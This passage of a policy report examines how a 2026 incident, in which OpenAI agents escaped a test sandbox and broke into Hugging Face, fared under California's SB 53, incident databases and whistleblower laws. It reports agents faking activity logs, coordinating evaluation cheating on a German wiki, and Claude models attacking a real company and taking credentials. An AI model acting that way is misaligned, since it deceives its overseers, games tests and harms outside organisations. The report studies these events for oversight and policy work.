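OpenAI told the public the day after it made the connection, faster than any of the AI laws in the table would have required. But the early accounts were incomplete, and the two companies described different routes into Hugging Face's systems. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read information. This is a good argument for requiring a quick first report and then corrections, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

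OpenAI had also failed to share information about the danger internally. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using it in late May. OpenAI now acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some early signals. A legal duty to report might give companies more reason to make sure such observations reach senior staff, but only if the duty covers what employees have seen.

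### Whether the incident met California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's conclusion is easy to defend on the clauses that require harm. Nobody died or was injured, and no evidence has emerged of the billion dollars in damage that would make the event a catastrophe under the law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a second reason: SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

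That second reason is less convincing. The exclusion covers an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas ExploitGym tests whether models can hack the software it gives them. OpenAI did not ask its agents to hide anything from its staff, yet METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Some of the earlier misbehaviour also took place during training, not in an evaluation. The deception clause could therefore apply if the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. But the text does not settle the matter, and a court might still agree with Snow because "materially increased" is vague and the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to cause a disaster.

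The law does not specify whose knowledge counts, which could matter just as much. The 15 days start when the developer "discovers" an incident. If the late-May observations had been reportable and the team's knowledge had counted as OpenAI's, the company would have had to file by about mid-June, nearly four weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the 15 days started only when OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August, after the public already knew.

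### The changes that OpenAI and Wiener wanted

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. In such an incident, a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

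This would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which SB 53 arguably did not. It might not have produced an earlier warning, because the agents the OpenAI team saw in late May were getting around OpenAI's own controls, not another organisation's. A definition that included a model's escape from its developer's test environment would have covered what the team saw, but it would also have led to more reports about minor failures.

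State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed. In July, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still strong but that the work was not finished. He later told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the incident. The vetoed bill's text supports that view. Its reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had died or been injured. The bill would also have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

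A spokesperson for Newsom replied that legislators had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. According to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California needs to make sure companies give the government enough information about serious incidents, and to work out which reports deserve attention first.

### What companies disclose by choice

Anthropic announced similar events within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Merken and Scarcella report that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* describes one of these cases, which occurred in a test that Anthropic ran with the security company Irregular. The test's fictional target had the same web address as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with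 several hundred rows of live data. Over four runs, the model kept attacking after recognising signs that the target was real.

Meta disclosed a similar case at about the same time. OpenAI also reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of hacking tests run by outside evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic or Meta incidents either. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had announced nothing comparable, but that does not mean nothing had happened.

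OpenAI kept at least one incident to itself. From mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, which they used to share tips on cheating in their evaluations. Outside researchers documented the activity, and Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI had known about it for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security breach but considered the wiki episode misalignment, meaning that a model's behaviour departs from its developer's intentions. OpenAI said it had traditionally written about misalignment in research papers and system cards, and it thought this case was similar to ones it had already described.

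That explanation is coherent, but it overlooks the people who ran the wiki. They had a practical reason to know whose software was filling their site, and a general discussion of misalignment in a system card would not have told them. The European rules might not have helped them either. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki episode doesn't fit neatly into either category.

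On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, and included reports on six cases from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases to publish.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI two months later. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports his view that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times, while the company's public log lists 28 incidents, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026). If both figures are correct and count the same kind of event, OpenAI has published about a third of the incidents. No court has tested the allegation yet,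 and the state and the company may disagree about what counts as losing control.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Two public databases collect incidents whether or not a law requires reporting them. The AI Incident Database is a non-profit project that accepts reports from anyone, usually in the form of news articles. An editor decides whether each report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Entry 1604 covers the Hugging Face incident, lists its editor and links to 12 reports, including OpenAI's own statements. Entry 1627 covers Anthropic's test, so the collection had grown to roughly 1,600 incidents by the summer of 2026.

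The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. Its software finds news stories, groups them and classifies them as incidents or hazards (events that could have led to harm). Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than a few editors could read, but it also makes grouping errors more likely. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) has a summary labelled as AI-generated and a notice that the entry does not represent the organisation's official views. Ten days after that entry, the monitor added *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), which covers the same intrusion and a breach at another company, Modal.

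The number of entries therefore depends on how each database divides events into incidents. The Hugging Face affair involved hundreds of agents, several weeks of activity and accounts on other services, so a database could reasonably count it as one incident or several.

News coverage distorts the totals further. If AI systems caused 200 incidents a year and the press reported 10% of them one year and 20% the next, a database that relies on news would show an increase from 20 to 40, although the actual number had stayed the same. After a famous case, reporters look harder for similar ones and companies review their old records, so a surge of entries after July 2026 would be weak evidence that AI systems had become more dangerous. Reporting delays also distort the timing of incidents. The wiki edits began in May but reached the news in September, so a chart by publication date would show them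 four months late.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* avoids part of this problem by using a narrower definition. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it concealed. Twenty-five cases involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. The catalogue is more informative about how agents misbehave than a count of news stories, but it can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because METR can include only cases that someone has documented.

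To identify a trend reliably, researchers would need to know how much the agents had been used and how closely anyone had monitored them. Ten escapes in a thousand test runs would be much more worrying than ten in a million. Developers have these figures, but neither SB 53's incident form nor the public databases require them.

### Confidential reports of near misses

Aviation has a well-established system for learning from near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such events to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the identifying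 details and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, their regulator, generally waives penalties for accidental violations they report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

AI developers could learn from one another in the same way. OpenAI's investigation found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym problems, and that these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. Other developers could respond by removing impossible problems from their tests or training their agents to stop when stuck. OpenAI also concluded that monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's intrusions also happened during hacking tests, so an early warning about such tests might have helped both companies.

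Companies may be reluctant to share such findings publicly while regulators are deciding whom to sue. California began investigating OpenAI after the company announced its role in the attack, and the complaint now uses OpenAI's incident log against it. Confidentiality would reduce that reluctance, especially for minor events that outsiders would never otherwise hear about.

However, confidential reporting would keep information from people who need it. Organisations that an agent has broken into must know which passwords to change, and customers and voters have an interest in knowing which developers keep losing control of their models. Fortune (2026) noted that the wiki case had renewed scrutiny of how openly AI companies disclose their failures. That scrutiny would have been impossible if the only record had been a confidential file. California's reports are already confidential, and in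 August that left even the chair of the responsible committee unsure whether companies were obeying the law.

The aviation model also includes public disclosure. It protects individual pilots and controllers more than airlines, and a separate agency investigates accidents and publishes its findings. An AI version could protect the engineer who reports a near miss, while requiring the company to notify any outside organisation its models have affected and to publish an account of what happened. However, a company may not know at first whether an event is a near miss. When the OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, other agents had already been editing the German wiki for about two weeks. A confidential report would therefore need to come with a short deadline for the company to find out where its agents have been.

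## Which AI workers the law protects when they report a danger

An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a member of that team had warned a government office, American law might not have stopped OpenAI from firing them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers an employee in a similar position and finds it unclear whether the law would have protected the warning.

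The United States has no general federal law against retaliation by private employers. Instead, Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and the states have added laws of varying breadth. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research organisation LawAI, judges sometimes protect workers whom no statute covers, but even lawyers often cannot predict when they will do so.

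A worker deciding whether to report a danger therefore needs to know whom the law protects, what they may report, how sure they must be, whom they may tell, who must prove what in a retaliation case, and what they receive if they win. An unfavourable answer to any of the first four questions can leave the worker unprotected. The table gives the answers for SB 53, New York's general labor law, the EU's Whistleblower Directive and a bill before the US Congress.

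| | California SB 53 | New York Labor Law, section 740 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees; individual independent contractors | Employees, the self-employed, former workers, job applicants, and staff of contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
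| What | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Violations of law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | AI-related violations of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
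| How sure | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Reasonable belief |
| Whom to tell | State attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | A supervisor, normally first; then a public body | The employer or an authority; the public in some circumstances | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act |
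| Proof | Worker shows the report contributed to the punishment; employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Worker proves retaliation; employer can defend itself by showing other grounds | Worker shows a report and a later harm; employer must justify its action | Same as California |
| Remedy | Court orders, legal fees and damages; state penalty of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, back pay, damages; penalty of up to $10,000; punitive damages for malicious conduct | Interim relief and full compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

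### Violation, danger or catastrophe

The four regimes differ little on how sure a worker must be, but much more on what the worker may report. In most cases about advanced AI, protection depends on what the worker reports, because many of the feared harms break no existing law.

A "violation of law" standard is the easiest to apply because the worker can compare the employer's conduct with a rule. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, uses this standard for employees in every industry. LawAI describes a hypothetical company whose tests show that a model gives extremely effective help with biological weapons once a user gets around its safeguards. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester who tells the government.

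A "substantial and specific danger" standard can protect workers who report a harm that no law prohibits. New York and Illinois apply it to private employers, and the federal government has applied it to its own employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required a catastrophe before a federal employee may speak up. The danger must still be specific. A general fear that AI is advancing too quickly would probably not qualify, while a test result showing that a named model can help make a nerve agent has a much better chance. New York also requires the danger to be to public health or safety, so an engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face intrusion would have had to argue that a break-in at a software company threatened one or the other.

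SB 53's clause on dangers covers only a specific and substantial danger that results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. This threshold concerns the size of the harm more than its likelihood. A tester who believes that a model has a 90% chance of contributing to 30 deaths cannot use the clause. A tester who sees a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths might be able to, but would have to persuade a court that a 1% chance is "material" and the danger "substantial". The clause would not normally cover a model that gives expert help with making a conventional bomb, even one that could kill hundreds, because conventional explosives are not on the act's list of weapons.

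LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that this threshold may deter people from reporting, because the effects of a new AI capability are hard to calculate. It adds that, under the older standard, employees can now report a breach of SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, public statements and incident reports as an ordinary violation of law, without estimating deaths. A developer that writes vague promises in its framework therefore reduces what its employees can safely report.

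### SB 53's covered employees

Any California employee can report a breach of SB 53 under the state's general law. Only a "covered employee" can also report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. The definition, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

It is unclear how many people that includes. LawAI suggests that a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, because some thefts of model weights are critical safety incidents. A narrow reading would cover only the staff who work on catastrophic risks. The courts may have to choose between these readings, and the first employee to learn whether the law protects them will probably have already lost their job. An engineer who discovers a dangerous capability while fixing an unrelated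 fault may fall outside both readings.

Under SB 53, covered employees can take their concerns to the state attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a "federal authority". The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. The act doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Employees can report violations of law to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, but the act doesn't list the office as a recipient for warnings about catastrophic risk.

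The recipients also have limited powers. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 could therefore protect an employee for giving a warning that nobody has the authority to act on.

The act helps workers more once a retaliation case begins. If an engineer reports a danger on Monday and the company dismisses the engineer on Friday, citing missed deadlines, the engineer must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have done so, it would win under the usual civil standard but should lose under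 this one.

According to the text on FindLaw, a judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. The state's own penalty is much weaker, since $10,000 would be 0.002% of the annual revenue of a company just large enough to count as a large frontier developer. Any real deterrent therefore has to come from the employee's lawsuit.

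### The anonymous channel inside the company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and any action taken. At least every three months, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, which makes it harder for the board to claim later that it was not told. Any officer or director whom a report accuses is left out.

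Anonymity may be hard to preserve, however. If only five people ran a test, a manager who reads a complaint about it can narrow the source to those five. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid the company to look for the source. The act calls for a "reasonable" process without defining one, so a company could assign it to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

Under the act, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger to use the channel, but needs "reasonable cause" for that belief to sue over retaliation. Someone who sincerely misreads a test result could therefore follow the company's procedure correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if a manager identifies and punishes them.

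### New York's general law and its appeal to AI workers

Section 740 of New York's labor law protects workers in every industry, including AI, who report violations of law or substantial dangers, even if a danger threatens only one person. This protection is considerably broader than SB 53's. But most of the leading American developers are based in California, and their employees there cannot normally rely on the New York law.

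Section 740 normally requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem before going to a public body. The law waives this step in several circumstances, such as when there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or when the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal evidence.

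In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints from employees and others. The RAISE Act would not take effect for more than three months, but section 740 already protected employees who reported dangers. In November, James also created a unit to protect residents' safety and privacy from AI, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026).

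It is hard for a worker to stay anonymous and keep the protection of section 740. A worker who raises a problem with a supervisor before filing an anonymous complaint is an obvious suspect, but one who skips the supervisor may lose the law's protection unless an exception applies. If the worker's name never comes out, it will also be hard to prove that a later dismissal was retaliation for the complaint. The portal is most useful to people who mainly want to inform officials and expect never to need a lawsuit.

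### The EU directive and the AI Office's reporting tool

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019 to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act, from 2 August 2026. Each member state applies the directive through its own legislation, so penalties and procedures vary.

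Of the four regimes, the directive protects the widest group. It covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, and it protects workers who report on other organisations they deal with through their jobs. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI considers the lack of protection for families a serious weakness in SB 53, because partners in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

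The directive covers reports of breaches, so a worker who reports only a danger is not protected. But a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording. Because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, a worker who sees a developer ignore a severe danger can often describe this as a breach. That would be harder under SB 53, which mainly requires developers to describe their own approach and follow it.

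Workers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. They can also go to the press and keep their protection if the authority fails to take appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. None of the three American texts protects workers who go to the press in this way. If a worker shows in court that they made a report and then suffered some harm at work, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must justify what it did.

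The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, about eight months before the EU's whistleblower directive covered such breaches. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. A worker in San Francisco could report a model sold in Europe, but European law may do little to help if a Californian employer then fires them.

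### The bills before Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers across the United States the same minimum protection. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, introduced it in May 2025. Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) gives AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a main reason for the bill.

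The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, covers artificial intelligence broadly, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. A worker could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if no final decision came within 180 days, sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill would also double back pay, so a worker on $200,000 a year who spent 18 months out of work would be owed $600,000 instead of $300,000, before interest, damages and legal fees.

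In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but want to remove one phrase. Under the bill, a worker who reports a danger that breaks no federal law is protected only if the report concerns a "failure to appropriately respond" to that danger. They say that the phrase is new to federal whistleblower law and that an employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. For example, a developer that added a filter blocking half of the dangerous requests might argue that it responded appropriately and that the worker has no protection.

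They may overstate the problem somewhat, because the bill also protects a worker who reasonably but mistakenly believes that the response was inadequate. Still, the phrase would give employers another point to dispute, and a worker who doesn't know how the company has responded would find it hard to judge whether the response was adequate. Removing the phrase would have few drawbacks.

Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. It covers violations of federal law but not of state law, although most American rules written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. It does not specify whether back pay includes company shares, which can make up about half of an engineer's pay. It also sets no fine for companies that retaliate. Two of the analysis's four writers advised the AI Office on its reporting channel. The analysis comes from organisations that campaign for stronger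 protection, so it lists more gaps than an employer's analysis would.

The bill has not advanced since its introduction and is still with the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as amendment 6115 to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which it said came from the version the committee reported on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July. A Senate floor amendment is not automatically part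 of either version, so these protections can become law through the defense bill only if the negotiators included them.

The Great American AI Act, a much broader AI proposal with support from both parties, also contains whistleblower protections. It was still a draft in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues judged Grassley's bill the strongest of the three proposals.

### An evaluator who works for a contractor

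The differences between these laws matter most for people who test a developer's models but aren't its employees. In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer hires a testing firm, and one of the firm's evaluators finds that a new model gives detailed help with making a nerve agent. The developer plans to release the model anyway. The evaluator believes it could contribute to hundreds of deaths and wants to tell the government, but knows of no law the developer has broken.

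SB 53 would not protect the evaluator in California, because its ban on retaliation applies only to frontier developers. The testing firm is not a frontier developer, and the company that is one doesn't employ the evaluator. California's general whistleblower law does apply to the testing firm, but it protects the evaluator only for reporting a suspected violation of the law. If the developer had publicly said that the tests found nothing worrying, that could be an illegal false statement, and the general law should then stop the testing firm from firing the evaluator for reporting it.

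New York's standard fits the danger well, but section 740 protects reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". The evaluator's employer is the testing firm, and the danger comes from the firm's client, the developer. The evaluator could argue that the firm's own work contributes to the danger, perhaps by helping the developer release the model, but might well lose. An evaluator who worked directly for the developer as an individual contractor would have a much better case.

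The EU directive would probably protect an evaluator in a member state. It covers reports of breaches by the client as well as the employer, and the evaluator could reasonably believe that releasing the model breaches the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The directive counts cancelling a contract for services as retaliation, and it also protects the firm that employs the whistleblower. If the model had no systemic risk under the AI Act and no other EU rule applied, the directive would not protect the evaluator either.

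The federal bill would help with only part of the problem. It defines the employer as whoever pays the worker, so it should stop the testing firm from dismissing the evaluator for going to a regulator. It would not clearly stop the developer from withdrawing the firm's access to its models or refusing to work with the firm again. The bill also protects internal warnings only if they go to someone at the evaluator's own employer, so a warning to the developer's safety team would not be protected. Gitau and colleagues add that some testing organisations have unpaid partnerships with developers, and they want the law to cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

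Whistleblower law has left out workers in other industries too. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. Gitau and colleagues write that the Labor Department read the act narrowly, which led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress later extended the act to employees of subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held that it also covers contractors' employees.

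Federal law also protects people who work for government contractors. On 30 November 2026, the House debated a bill to strengthen that protection but postponed the vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). The bill is not specific to AI.

### Whether late amendments hollowed out SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53 protected both employees and contractors at frontier developers, but contractors were removed while the bill was going through the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

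The criticism is right that the law protects too few people. The final text excludes contractors, though developers often hire them to test models and look for ways around their safeguards, which makes them some of the people most likely to find a danger. It also protects only some employees when they report a catastrophic risk.

The amendments reduced the number of people protected but widened what those people may report. The version that LawAI analysed required a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final act lowers that threshold to 50. Beyond such risks, the earlier version covered only false or misleading statements about how the company managed them, whereas the final act covers any breach of SB 53's rules for developers.

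Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also objects that SB 53 lacks proper remedies and a deadline for bringing a case. The complaint about remedies is only partly fair, since the law provides for court orders and legal fees and adds to the remedies in California's existing labor law.

### The case for narrow protection

If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a competitor's engineer and obtain the competitor's research, or even its model weights, on the pretext of a safety concern. LawAI argues that developers would then have less reason to invest in research.

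Since 2016, federal trade secret law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It is unclear whether this exception covers an evaluator who reports a danger that breaks no law, even in a state whose employment law protects the report. In New York, for example, the law could prevent the employer from dismissing the evaluator, but the employer might still be able to bring a trade secrets claim.

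Narrow coverage may also reduce the number of mistaken reports. For example, a developer's 200 safety staff might make four reports a year, two of them well founded, while its 3,000 other workers might make 30, three of them well founded. Extending the law from the safety staff to everyone would raise the number of real problems reported from two to five, but officials would have to read 34 reports instead of four. A specialist office could manage that, but one with no AI experts might not.

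Concern about trade secrets is mainly a reason to limit who can receive a report, rather than who can make one. A contractor who confidentially gives test results to the attorney general poses no greater risk to trade secrets than an employee who does the same. The risk of mistaken reports is a stronger objection to broader coverage, but requiring reasonable belief already excludes the weakest reports from protection. Broader coverage would also need a secure government office with enough expertise to recognise serious warnings, and California has not yet clearly given that job to anyone.

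## Why AI workers stay silent, and what happens when they speak

A worker who knows the whistleblower laws and which official to call may still have strong reasons to say nothing. Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI had to choose between their right to criticise the company and shares that could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI has since dropped that condition, but in autumn 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, who say that how they were dismissed has made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

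### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which employees earn, or "vest", in stages over several years. Employees normally keep their vested equity when they resign, but OpenAI told departing employees they could lose theirs if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement.

A non-disparagement agreement can forbid more than a nondisclosure agreement, which covers confidential information such as an unpublished test result. It can also forbid opinions based entirely on public information, such as that the company released a model too early. OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement applied to people who had already decided to leave and no longer had a job there to protect by staying quiet.

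Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Kokotajlo said it was about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said it had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling vested equity. Kokotajlo's nondisclosure agreement remained in force.

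Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who stayed and tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish.

In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), they alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up the payments that Congress intended for whistleblowers, and had required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies to obstruct reports to the agency.

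The complaint also treated broken safety promises as securities fraud, because they could mislead investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument would not help employees of a company that had made no safety promises.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

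The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles, which appear in the full text that VentureBeat reprinted. Companies would stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risk. They would let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would tolerate open criticism as long as it didn't reveal trade secrets. They would not punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies have the most reason to resist the last principle, because an employee could decide that a channel had failed even though managers had investigated the concern and reasonably disagreed.

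Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. The agreements they were protesting against explain some of that vagueness, since a person still bound by a nondisclosure agreement cannot safely describe a particular test. But readers could not tell whether a signatory knew of a serious hidden fault or was only generally uneasy.

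### Internal hotlines and what staff expect from them

OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Warren and Trahan, two Democratic lawmakers, wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI protected whistleblowers, because reports of the company's conduct differed from his public comments. OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required strict rules against retaliation and channels for reporting concerns, and a group of senators asked, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Schatz, whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself.

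In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 has since required large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, but it does not require them to publish its rules. Publication lets employees read the policy before they need it, perhaps with a lawyer, without revealing their interest to their employer.

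According to Wilson and colleagues, OpenAI has said that it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies. This statement is weaker than a promise not to punish people who make them, and it does not appear to cover disclosures to Congress.

Wilson and colleagues also quote from an anonymous survey of AI employees. One respondent expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for an urgent problem, but would have preferred a more structured channel. A third did not know of any government channel and believed using one would have breached the company's confidentiality agreements.

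Readers cannot tell from the quotations how common these views are, because they come without figures and one of the organisations behind the paper both ran the survey and campaigns for stronger protection. But the respondents describe problems that a ban on dismissal would not solve. A manager who stops giving someone interesting work leaves much less evidence than one who fires them. The third respondent may also have been wrong about the law, since companies generally cannot use a contract to stop staff from reporting crimes. Wilson and colleagues want to require companies to tell employees about their rights, which would be an easy way to correct such mistakes.

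### Two warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures. The New York Times, which saw the employees' emails, reported on them on 29 September 2026, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of that report.

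The emails are strong evidence that the employees gave the warning, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees themselves. OpenAI later concluded that better monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach, which supports the employees' concern.

These employees took a specific problem to managers who had the power to fix it, as companies usually ask people with concerns to do. The report did not name them, and the public learned of the warning only after the harm had happened. An internal channel does little to protect the public if the people who receive the warning are also responsible for meeting the release date.

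### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

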